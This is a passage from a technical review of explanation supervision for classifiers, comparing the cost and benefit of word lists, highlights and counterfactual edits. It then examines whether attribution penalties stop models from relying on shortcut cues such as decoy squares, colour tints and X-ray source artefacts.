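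The number of marks a person makes is a poor measure of how long an explanation takes to collect. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked on images in rounds of up to four clicks. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three, and people took about four seconds even when they made no clicks. They presumably spend much of the time looking at the image, so halving the number of marks need not halve the time.

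### A worked budget

A team that wants to add explanations to 1,000 labelled film reviews would need about 31 hours to highlight them all at the crowdworkers' speed of 110.31 seconds per review. The team could instead make a word list from 100 suggested words, as many as Druck and colleagues' users judged for each task. The table estimates how long this would take, using the DUALIST times. The estimate includes time for one person to read some reviews first and for another to check the finished list.

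| Step | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read 100 reviews | 100 × 10.8 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Judge 100 suggested words | 100 × 3.2 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Type in 20 more words | 20 × 5.9 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Check all 120 words | 120 × 3.2 seconds | 6 minutes |
| **Total for the list** | | **32 minutes** |

By this estimate, the highlights take 58 times as long as the list. But the two sets of times come from different people doing different tasks. Joshi and colleagues' crowdworkers took 13 times as long to label a short review as DUALIST users took to label a document.

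Measuring both times relative to labelling time gives a fairer comparison. For the crowdworkers, highlighting a review took 78% as long as labelling it. If the same were true of DUALIST users, they would highlight a review in about 8.5 seconds and all 1,000 in 2.4 hours, about four and a half times as long as the list. This estimate is rough, because Zaidan and colleagues' annotators all took longer to highlight reasons than to label a review.

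The time saved also depends on the length of the list. Judging and checking 1,000 words at DUALIST speeds would take 1.8 hours, which would remove most of the saving. A word list takes little time mainly because a short one can be enough and the same list works for any number of reviews. With 10,000 reviews, the highlighting would take ten times as long, but the list would take no longer.

The team doesn't have to highlight every review, though. In 32 minutes, a person could highlight 17 reviews at the crowdworkers' speed or about 220 at the faster speed. The team may therefore be choosing between a short list and a small number of highlights.

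### Costs that are easy to miss

A person also needs to know the subject to write a good list. In Raghavan and colleagues' study, people with little background knowledge found words very hard to judge. For example, "ct", short for "cents", helped identify news about company earnings, but one user failed to mark it as relevant because she didn't recognize the abbreviation until she later read the documents. The budget above therefore allows for reading reviews first.

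But a lack of expertise can affect document labels even more. In the same study, a user with no background in finance kept confusing articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions. She still found 14 of the 20 most informative features, with five false alarms. Judging whether a word is likely to separate the topics is easier than deciding what an article is about.

Someone also has to find good candidate words for the list. To estimate the time saved, Druck and colleagues assumed that a document takes five times as long to label as a word. For film reviews, their simulated annotator kept about five of the 50 words that a topic model suggested. The resulting classifier did about as well as one trained on 20 labelled reviews, so the list took half as long to make as the labels. The list of about 44 words came from 50 candidates chosen using the true labels, and its classifier matched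 one trained on 150 labelled reviews. Making that list would be 15 times faster than labelling the reviews, but a team starting a new task doesn't have the labels needed to choose such candidates. For university web pages, the topic model's suggestions saved no time.

Checking matters too, because people include more words than they need. The three users in Druck and colleagues' experiment labelled 96% of the words that the simulated annotator would have kept, but these made up only 62% of all the words they labelled. Druck and colleagues judged most of the additional words moderately relevant.

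The work of compiling a dictionary is easy to overlook when a published one is available. In their time study, Joshi and colleagues did not count the work behind their list of about 170,000 words and phrases, which they drew from two dictionaries. They had to remove 136 entries on which the two disagreed. Judging 170,000 entries at 3.2 seconds each would take 151 hours, about five times as long as highlighting 1,000 reviews at the crowdworkers' speed. A team studying sentiment can reuse a published dictionary, but a team with a more unusual task may have to write its own list.

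*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a system that generates labelling rules, some of them written by the language model GPT-4.1. Using GPT-4.1 cost between \$0.005 and \$0.130 per 1,000 examples labelled. If a person has to check the rules, their time would probably cost more than the model.

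## How much each kind of explanation teaches

A short word list takes less time to make than a full set of highlights, but that helps little if a model learns less from the list. Few researchers have trained the same model on both. The few who did worked mostly with film reviews and found little difference.

### Highlights made by a program

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, tried to replace Zaidan and colleagues' hand-collected highlights with automatically generated ones. They kept everything else the same, including the film reviews and the use of contrast examples, which require the classifier to be less sure of a label when a highlighted passage is missing.

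One source was a list of about 8,000 words, each marked as positive, negative or neutral. A program extracted the sentences containing these words from each review and kept a sentence only if most of its opinion words agreed with the review's label. For example, it would discard "Slow start but wonderful ending" if "slow" counts as negative and "wonderful" as positive, because the two words tie.

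A second source was OpinionFinder, an existing program that finds phrases expressing opinions. Yessenalina and colleagues put its sentences through the same filter. As a control, they also marked a random quarter of the sentences in each review, about the share that contained a human highlight.

The filter turns a class-level list into instance-level highlights without anyone having to reread the reviews. The list records which words are positive in general, and each review's label determines which of its sentences count as reasons.

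| Source of the highlights | Agreement with human highlights (F1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.56% |
| Random sentences | 27.3% | 90.00% |
| Word list | 52.6% | 91.39% |
| OpinionFinder | 49.5% | 91.78% |
| People | – | 91.61% |
| People and OpinionFinder together | – | 92.50% |

The word list and OpinionFinder did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference. Combining OpinionFinder with human highlights gave a significant further gain, so the two sources were not interchangeable.

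Random sentences produced nearly half the gain that human highlights did. On product reviews, they did about as well as the other automatic methods. For book reviews, for example, accuracy rose from 80.20% to 82.05% with random sentences and to 82.75% with the word list. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that almost any sentence in a product review is a reasonable explanation, because such reviews are short and about 78% of their sentences express an opinion, compared with about 25% in the film reviews.

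Agreement with human highlights was also a poor guide to accuracy. OpinionFinder was trained on news articles, which are mostly negative in tone, and its F1 agreement with the highlights was only 31.9% on positive reviews, compared with 59.5% on negative ones. OpinionFinder still gave the highest accuracy of the three automatic methods.

The main advantage of human highlights is that they reflect context, but the classifier in this experiment could make little use of context because it had only one weight per word. In one positive review, the annotator highlighted a passage calling the film "impossible to hate", which OpinionFinder left out. From the human highlight, the classifier would learn that "hate" is a positive word.

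### Highlights and lists on the same reviews

Joshi and colleagues compared the two levels by training BigBird, a transformer that can use context, on short film reviews, once with highlights and once with their list of about 170,000 words and phrases. They computed attributions with input-times-gradient and used mean absolute error as the explanation loss. To keep the comparison fair, they withheld highlights from the 7% of reviews that contained no listed word.

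The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. Every row shows accuracy except the last, which shows the share of reviews for which the model was correct on the original and all its edited versions.

| Test | Labels only | Highlights | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, the same source as the training data | 94.22 | 94.11 | 94.53 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 90.72 | 92.02 | 92.02 |
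| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 92.07 | 94.55 | 94.10 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 89.83 | 95.50 | 95.83 |
| Contrast set | 73.90 | 81.48 | 83.47 |

Neither kind of explanation made much difference on reviews from the training source, but both helped by similar amounts on reviews from other sources. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the list transfers well because it covers sentiment words in general, while the highlights reflect features specific to the short film reviews.

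The choice of loss mattered more than the level of explanation. With highlights and input-times-gradient, accuracy on Movies ranged from 84.50% with the order loss to 95.50% with mean absolute error. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the order loss is too weak, because a tiny difference in scores is enough to satisfy it, and that most of the other losses are too strict, because highlighted words aren't equally important. The attribution method also mattered. With last-layer attention and mean absolute error, highlights reached 96.17% on Movies, compared with 94.33% for the list.

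The list's lead on the contrast set is doubtful. On the edited reviews alone, both models scored 89.82%. The list's figure of 83.47% also appears, with the same standard deviation, in the results for last-layer attention, which suggests a copying error. With a different loss, the model trained on the list judged 90.64% of the originals and 89.82% of the edited versions correctly. If each review has only one edited version, the model must have judged both correctly in at least 80.46% of pairs, so the reported figure of 79.58% looks impossible.

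The list did worse on functional tests, which check one skill at a time using artificial sentences, here about flights. Some tests change the vocabulary or add typing errors, while others alter the logic or swap names, places and numbers. With input-times-gradient and mean absolute error, highlights lowered the average failure rate compared with the labels-only model, but the list did not. Joshi and colleagues suggest that relying on a general list may make it harder for a model to handle sentences that need more specific knowledge.

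The individual results are mixed, however. In one test, which changes positive sentences into negative ones and includes distracting text, the labels-only model failed 32.2% of the time and the model trained on the list failed 49.8%. Two tables in the same paper give different figures for highlights, 35.0% and 44.4%. In a test that changes negative sentences into positive ones, the list reduced failures from 59.7% to 40.9%.

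The averages also exaggerate small differences. Joshi and colleagues rescaled each test's results between the best and the worst model, so a gap of half a point can count as much as a gap of twenty. On the test that swapped names, for instance, the failure rate was 0.70% with labels only and 1.11% with the list.

More highlights didn't steadily improve the results either. This table shows accuracy on Movies when a random share of the training reviews had highlights.

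| Reviews with highlights | None | 5% | 15% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Movies | 89.83% | 92.39% | 86.22% | 89.78% | 95.50% |

There is no obvious reason why highlighting 15% of reviews should be worse than highlighting none, so much of this pattern is probably variation between runs. The choice of which reviews to highlight may also matter. When Joshi and colleagues used highlights for the 5% of reviews where the labels-only model's highest attributions were weakest, accuracy was 96.50%.

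A word list suits film reviews because many words express the same sentiment in almost any review. For natural language inference, where the important words depend on the pair of sentences, Joshi and colleagues tested highlights but no list. Highlights, used with input-times-gradient and mean absolute error, raised F1 from 46.15% to 52.41% on pairs from another dataset.

### The same method over 15 runs

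Three runs are too few for results that vary this much. Labels-only accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.79 points. Runs of 94%, 94% and 82%, for example, would average 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.9, so one bad run could account for most of the apparent benefit of explanations.

The gap between 89.83% and 95.50% is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. However, Joshi and colleagues describe the method's gains on other datasets as statistically significant. The contrast-set gain from highlights, at about 2.6 standard errors, is somewhat stronger evidence.

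Ferreira and colleagues trained 15 models for each method, using highlights, BigBird and mean absolute error. The table gives the models' average F1 scores, as percentages, for ordinary joint training.

| Test set | Labels only | Highlights, input-times-gradient | Highlights, last-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 94.36 | 94.13 | 94.33 |
| Movies | 91.01 | 91.11 | 93.10 |
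| Yelp | 94.41 | 94.72 | 95.09 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 91.20 | 91.30 | 91.87 |
| Amazon (films and television) | 83.89 | 84.29 | 84.10 |

The gain on Movies was 0.1 points with input-times-gradient, compared with the 5.7 Joshi and colleagues reported, and 2.1 points with last-layer attention, compared with their 6.3. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the average improvement came from fewer bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation fell from 4.38 points with labels only to 2.44 with guided attention.

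Ferreira and colleagues report F1, which averages performance over the two classes, while Joshi and colleagues report accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the length of training separately for each method, whereas Joshi and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed. Tuning can improve the labels-only model, which leaves less room for explanations to improve it further. Ferreira and colleagues' Movies test set had 399 reviews because they combined the validation and test data.

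The highlights may also come less directly from people than their name suggests. Ferreira and colleagues used a heuristic from an earlier paper to produce the highlights for the short reviews, and Joshi and colleagues cite the same paper for their data.

Ferreira and colleagues didn't train on a word list, so it is unclear whether the list's gain would shrink as well. The near tie between highlights and the list in the three-run experiment could mean that both teach about the same amount, or that the highlight and list runs happened to avoid a bad result while the labels-only runs did not.

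### How explanations rule out models

Theory suggests that explanations help, especially when labels are scarce, because they narrow the choice of models. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) used this idea to derive an upper bound on a model's error.

Let $H$ be the set of candidate models. An explanation adds a constraint, such as "the derivative for this word should be close to zero", and a loss measures how badly a model violates it. Let $H_\tau$ be the models whose average violation is at most $\tau$. Training then chooses the model $h$ that makes the fewest errors on $n$ labelled examples while keeping the average violation on $k$ other examples to at most $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new data satisfies

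$$\text{err}(h) \le \text{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon}) + 2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the error of the best model in $H_{\tau-\varepsilon}$. The second uses Rademacher complexity, $R_n$, which measures how well a set of models can fit $n$ random labels. If a set can fit almost any labels, a good fit to the real ones is weak evidence that the model will do well on new data. The third term shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows.

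Without explanations, the limit has nearly the same form, but its first term uses the best model in all of $H$ and its second uses the complexity of all of $H$. An explanation therefore improves the limit if it lowers the complexity by more than it raises the error of the best remaining model.

The quantity $\varepsilon$ allows for the fact that training checks the constraint on only $k$ examples:

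$$\varepsilon = 2R_k(G) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here $G$ is the set of violation losses for all the candidate models. The level of the explanation affects $k$. If people explain 100 examples one at a time, $k$ is 100, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the square-root part of $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15. If they state a general rule that a program can check on any text, $k$ can include 10,000 unlabelled documents, and the same part falls to about 0.015. Pukdee and colleagues similarly note that a constraint with a known formula can apply to any unlabelled example, while separate explanations may be expensive.

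They work out the reduction in complexity for a simple case. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the models are linear, and the constraint requires the weights to point within an angle $\tau$ of a direction suggested by an expert. Compared with the standard limit on complexity, the new limit is smaller by the factor

$$p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad p = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

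The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, $p$ is 0.998 and the factor is about 0.10. The limit on complexity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples, so 100 labelled examples with this constraint give about the same limit as 10,000 without it.

The constraint can also exclude every good model. Suppose the correct direction is 30 degrees away from the expert's suggestion, so that every permitted model is at least 24 degrees off. If the inputs are evenly spread, each of these models misclassifies at least 24/180 of them, about 13%, and more labelled data cannot bring the error below that. Widening the permitted angle to 30 degrees allows the correct model, but it also raises the factor to 0.5. The constraint then helps as much as having four times as many labelled examples, instead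 of a hundred times as many.

For a neural network with one hidden layer, a constraint on the derivatives improves the standard limit only if the deviation it permits is less than two thirds of the average weight allowed per hidden unit. A network with more units therefore needs a tighter constraint.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect general rules on text from YouTube and Yelp. In a Yelp review, for example, "delicious" might indicate a positive opinion. Their method trains a "teacher" model to satisfy the rules while staying close to the main model's current predictions on unlabelled text. The main model then learns from both the labels and the teacher's predictions. In most settings, this worked better than directly penalising the main model for breaking the rules. It also usually did better than self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled text,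 so the unlabelled text alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Explaining why two examples differ

Another line of theory counts the mistakes a learner makes before it has learned a task. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) studies a setting that Bar Oz and colleagues later generalized. In this setting, the examples belong to $m$ groups, which the learner doesn't know. Each group has one label, and several groups can share a label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature holds for every member of one and no member of the other.

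Feedback works as in the horse and zebra example. If the learner calls a dolphin a fish and cites a halibut as its reason, the teacher corrects the label and might point out that the halibut has gills and the dolphin doesn't.

This feedback combines the two levels. The teacher responds to a mistake on a single example, but the feature applies to every member of both groups.

Sabato's algorithm turns the feedback into a list of rules. Each rule starts with a label and no conditions. When a rule gives the wrong label, the algorithm adds a condition to it, such as "has gills" to the rule for fish. If no rule matches an example, the algorithm guesses the label of the first example it saw, and it creates a new rule if that guess is wrong.

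The algorithm must also handle exceptions, rounds where the teacher's label or feature doesn't fit the groups. A correct rule needs at most $m-1$ conditions, one to exclude each of the other groups. A rule with $m$ conditions must therefore come from an exception or contain an error caused by one, so the algorithm deletes it.

This gives the limit on mistakes. With at most $k$ exceptions, the algorithm creates at most $m+k$ rules. Each rule makes at most $m-1$ mistakes, except that a deleted rule makes one more, and the algorithm deletes at most $k$ rules. The total is at most

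$$(m+k)(m-1) + k = m(m-1) + mk$$

With 10 groups and 5 exceptions, the limit is 90 + 50 = 140 mistakes. It doesn't depend on how many features exist, even if there are infinitely many. For an earlier algorithm, the limit grew with the square of the number of exceptions.

Bar Oz and colleagues have a general result for problems without this group structure. With a limit of 90 mistakes under perfect feedback and 5 exceptions, their formula $(k+1)d + k$ gives a limit of 545 mistakes. Knowing that the examples fall into groups reduces this limit to about a quarter.

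More structure can further reduce how much each exception adds to the limit on mistakes. If every group has a different label, a randomized algorithm makes at most $2m(m-1) + 6k$ mistakes on average for $m$ groups and $k$ exceptions. With 10 groups, each exception adds 6 to the limit instead of 10. The limit with no exceptions is higher, at 180 instead of 90, so the new limit is lower only when there are at least 23 exceptions.

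### Ten words out of a thousand

A correct list of relevant words can replace many labels. Suppose a classifier uses 1,000 words, and only 10 of them indicate the label. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 words from 1,000. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the possibilities, so it would take at least 78 labels to guarantee finding the right set. A person who knows the 10 words can list them all at once.

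Now suppose people highlight words in examples instead, and each example reveals two of the 10 words at random. The first example reveals two new words, but later ones increasingly repeat words the learner has already seen. Any given word has an 80% chance of not being highlighted in each example, so after $t$ examples the learner has seen an average of $10(1 - 0.8^t)$ of the words.

| Highlighted examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
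|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words found on average | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.6 |

Finding all 10 words takes about 14 examples on average. The last word alone takes five of them, because each new example has a one-in-five chance of revealing it. If each example revealed only one word, finding all 10 would take about 29.

Real lists are rarely complete. In Raghavan and colleagues' study, people recognized 65% of the most informative features. Here, a list with 6.5 of the 10 words would teach about as much as five highlighted examples, and highlighting more examples would soon teach more than the list unless someone added words to it.

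Real words also vary in how common they are. If an important word occurs in 1% of reviews, an annotator has to read an average of 100 reviews to find it once. Someone writing a list might think of it immediately or forget it, but forgetting it does limited harm because the word affects only 1% of reviews.

Highlights can also show how much a word matters, an advantage the example leaves out. If annotators highlight "wonderful" in 40 reviews and "decent" in three, the training data contains more evidence about "wonderful". A plain list gives both words the same importance unless its author adds weights, which people may find hard to judge.

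The example also assumes that the model starts with no information about the words. A pretrained transformer already represents many words with similar meanings in similar ways, so a highlight on "wonderful" may also affect how it treats "marvellous". If it also trains on thousands of labelled reviews, it may have little left to learn from either form of explanation. That would fit the small changes on short film reviews in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues and by Ferreira and colleagues.

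### One wrong word

If the person adds an eleventh word to the list by mistake, and it occurs in 300 of 1,000 training reviews, the program will wrongly mark it as important in all 300.

Annotators highlighting the same 1,000 reviews could also make 300 wrong marks. If those marks fall at random among the 990 irrelevant words, each word receives about 0.3 wrong marks on average, and the chance that even one of them receives five or more is less than 2%. Each of the 10 important words receives about 200 correct marks. A program could therefore remove nearly all the errors by ignoring words that annotators rarely highlight. It couldn't do that with the list, which doesn't distinguish the wrong word from the 10 correct ones.

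The harm depends on how the list enters training. Suppose someone has wrongly labelled "film" as a positive feature, and half of the 300 reviews that contain it are negative. Druck and colleagues' constraint would set a target of 0.9 for the average positive prediction over these reviews. To meet it, a model that makes confident predictions would have to call 270 of them positive, although only 150 are, so it would get at least 120 wrong. Labelled documents would work against this error, but their method doesn't use any.

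Joshi and colleagues' list would do less damage because it doesn't link words to classes, so the labels would still determine whether "film" counts for or against a positive classification.

Highlights lose their advantage when annotators make the same mistake. If most of them treat a famous actor's name as a reason for praise, the error repeats across reviews, just as it would if the name were on a word list. Counting marks won't reveal the problem, because the name looks like any other important word. Once someone notices the mistake, a list is easier to fix, because deleting one word corrects all 300 reviews. With highlights, someone has to check each mark on the name, because in a few reviews the actor's performance may be the reason for the verdict.

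## Whether explanation supervision stops models using shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. Test data from the same source usually contains the same cue, so a model that relies on it still scores well. Researchers detect this reliance by testing the model on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

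### Decoys in small networks

Ross and colleagues based their gradient penalty on the argument that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour.

They tested this on handwritten digits with grey squares whose shade indicates the digit only in the training images, a set-up that Friedrich and colleagues later used. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. Penalizing the derivatives inside the squares raised test accuracy to the level reached without squares.

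In another experiment, Ross and colleagues joined the tumour measurements of 100 patients to measurements of 100 iris flowers, with one species of flower for each diagnosis. The network's average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they penalized the network in training for relying on the four flower measurements, removing them made almost no difference to accuracy.

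The squares appeared in different corners, so each image needed its own mask, while one statement about the flower columns covered every patient. The penalty worked in both cases, but the networks were small and the researchers knew exactly where each shortcut was.

Shortcuts also make it hard to choose the weight $\lambda$. If the validation data contains the shortcut too, the model that exploits it most will score best. Ross and colleagues therefore matched the sizes of the two losses instead of relying on validation accuracy.

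They also tried a method for cases where nobody has marked the shortcut. A program trains one network, marks the features with the largest derivatives, and trains another network that avoids them. On the digits, one round was enough to recover the accuracy lost to the squares. A person would still have to decide which network uses the right features.

### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether explanation supervision works against different kinds of shortcut. They pasted small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags onto photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained networks to name the item. They then added one of three cues:

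- a coloured square in the upper-left corner;
- a background whose subject goes with the item, such as ships behind shirts;
- a colour cast, which tints the whole picture.

The cue matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A network trained at the 95% level that used only the cue would score 95% on test images with the same match rate and 10% on images with random cues, since there are ten classes.

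They added each of the four objectives in VisFIS to the task loss separately. In the table, $f(x)$ is the network's predicted probabilities and $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The mask value $m_i$ is 1 for pixels on the item and 0 elsewhere. The attribution $a_i$ is the size of the derivative at pixel $i$, scaled so that the attributions sum to 1.

| Objective | Loss | What it encourages |
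|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $-\ln f_y(x_{\text{item}})$ | The right answer when the network receives only the item, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}(f(x_{\text{rest}}), \text{uniform})$ | Equal probabilities for all ten classes when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | $\sum_i a_i(1-m_i)$ | No attribution outside the mask |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(a, m)$ | Attribution spread evenly over the mask |

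Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images that the network trains on, while invariance and alignment constrain its attributions. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, the item covers the first two, and the attributions are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The invariance loss is 0.4 and the alignment loss is about 0.23. If all the attribution moves to the first pixel, the invariance loss drops to 0, but the alignment loss rises to 0.29 because the second pixel now has no attribution.

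Training on the item alone gave the clearest improvement, raising accuracy on images with random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. These figures are for ResNet18, a convolutional network trained from scratch. The conclusions were similar for a pretrained vision transformer, which had less room for improvement.

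The gains came mostly when the shortcut was strongly linked to the class. None of the objectives helped noticeably when the training data contained no shortcut. Accuracy often fell on images that kept the shortcut, as expected if the network uses it less.

Even the modest gains may be overstated. Dembinsky and colleagues report results for the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the test images with random cues. A team that doesn't know the shortcut couldn't make such a test set. The masks were also exact, because a program made them from the original pictures of the items.

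Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on the item alone and on the cue alone to see which they relied on. The Sufficiency objective most reliably shifted performance towards the item, especially with the coloured square and with strongly linked backgrounds. The Uncertainty objective sometimes made networks worse at using the cue, but often made them worse at recognizing the item too. The benefits of the four objectives didn't add up when all four were combined, although the combination had worked best in the original VisFIS experiments.

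### Why a mask can't remove a tint

Cutting out the item removes a square in the corner and most of the background, but not a colour tint, because the tint also covers the item. If shirts usually have a red tint in training, the cut-out shirt is still red, so a network can satisfy the sufficiency objective by learning that red means shirt.

Penalizing attributions has a similar weakness. If the network reads the tint only from pixels on the shirt, all its attribution is inside the mask and the invariance loss is zero. A mask shows where the evidence should be, but doesn't indicate whether the network should use the shirt's shape or its colour. In the experiment, sufficiency helped less against tints than against squares. Invariance and alignment did relatively better against tints, but their gains were small.

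### More plausible but not always more faithful

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness by deleting pixels, once from highest to lowest attribution and once in the reverse order. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly in the first case and slowly in the second.

When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, training for sufficiency improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the item, but this faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods tested. With the coloured square, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance on the item and agreement with the mask, but it also made the explanations less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the explanations towards the item more than it shifted the network's behaviour. An explanation of the original network could score well by highlighting the square,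 since that network used it.

Attribution penalties may still improve. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that ordinary attributions are too unreliable to be good training targets. Their objective makes explanations more robust while discouraging shortcuts, and they report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods.

### Better localization without better generalization

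Before the clothing experiment, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had found that heat maps could improve without predictions improving, and vice versa. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in testing 90% came from the other. A circular mask excluded the edges of each X-ray, because earlier networks had used the patient's shoulder to tell the sources apart.

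A similar experiment linked pneumonia to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Here, radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

The table gives two scores for each task, AUC and overlap. AUC measures how well the model separates sick patients' X-rays from healthy patients' X-rays, and guessing would give 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the strongest attributions, divided by the total area they cover together.

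| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff trains the network to have similar internal representations of an image and a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. GradMask penalizes the derivatives of the difference between the two class scores with respect to pixels outside the mask.

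On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing, while ActDiff predicted best but had slightly less overlap than the ordinary network. Shuffling the pixels outside the mask improved prediction but reduced overlap on both tasks.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. Some misleading cues may also lie inside the mask. They caution that their datasets were small and that the changes between training and testing were severe. In a simpler experiment, where networks counted crosses and a box in the corner revealed the answer, better overlap did accompany better prediction.

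Guidance can also hurt performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When the heart data had no link between source and disease, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, while GradMask left it almost unchanged at 0.94.

### Editing text instead of marking it

People can also show which words matter by changing them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This is called counterfactual editing because it produces the review that someone with the opposite opinion might have written.

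Counterfactual editing breaks accidental links between words and labels. Suppose "romantic" appears in 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones. If an editor reverses the verdict of all 100 reviews but keeps the word, the combined set has "romantic" in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. The word no longer predicts the label, and nobody had to identify it as a shortcut.

Kaushik and colleagues compared 3,400 ordinary reviews with an equal number made up half of original reviews and half of edited versions of them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) and BERT.

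| Test data | SVM, ordinary | SVM, with edits | BERT, ordinary | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Training on the edits slightly reduced accuracy on the original kind of review and improved it on every other test set. The last three rows are the best evidence. The edited test reviews are weaker evidence because they came from the same editing process as the training edits.

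Editing doesn't remove every cue that a team might want a model to ignore. Workers changed star ratings along with the text, for example from 3/10 to 8/10, so an "8/10" at the end of a review would still predict a positive label, and a classifier could keep relying on it.

Editing is also slow. In pilot studies, each review took about five minutes. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews, or about 417 hours of work at that speed. The comparison in the table uses equal numbers of reviews and does not include the editing time.

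The evidence for a benefit is weaker in natural language inference. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited sentence pairs helped no more than the same number of ordinary pairs and could make models less robust on difficult examples. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to collect edits as training data.

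It is also unclear how much a pretrained model needs the exact words that people identified. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), an SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell from 79.9% to 75.9% as noise in the words marked as reasons rose from 0% to 100%. Over the same range, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 76.2% to 79.3%.

Language models can now do much of the editing. *CREST* (2023) found that adding machine-made edits equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved results on other datasets more than human edits did. Adding many more edits didn't steadily increase the benefit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes to the text, and its generated reviews also beat human edits in some settings.

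### Penalizing a direction inside the network

A program can't search for a tint the way it can search for an identity term, and a mask can't isolate a tint, so tints need a different kind of class-level correction. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) represent a shortcut as a direction in the network's internal activations.

Their method requires a set of images labelled only by whether the cue is present. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one layer for image $x$, and let $t$ be 1 if the image has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With bars for averages, the direction is

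$$h = \sum_x (a(x) - \bar a)(t - \bar t)$$

Suppose the layer has two units, and two images with a timestamp both give activations of (3, 1), while two without one both give (1, 1). The formula gives $h = (2, 0)$, so the timestamp affects only the first unit. Further training then adds a penalty on how much the class score changes along this direction:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = (\nabla_a f \cdot h)^2$$

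If the score is $0.8a_1 + 0.5a_2$ and $h$ is scaled to length 1, the penalty is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the first weight, and the second weight doesn't affect it.

Dreyer and colleagues compared this with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, which needs a mask. The table gives the percentage accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on test images that contain the cue.

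| Cue | Can a mask isolate it? | Labels only | Mask penalty | Direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brightness in hand X-rays | No | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
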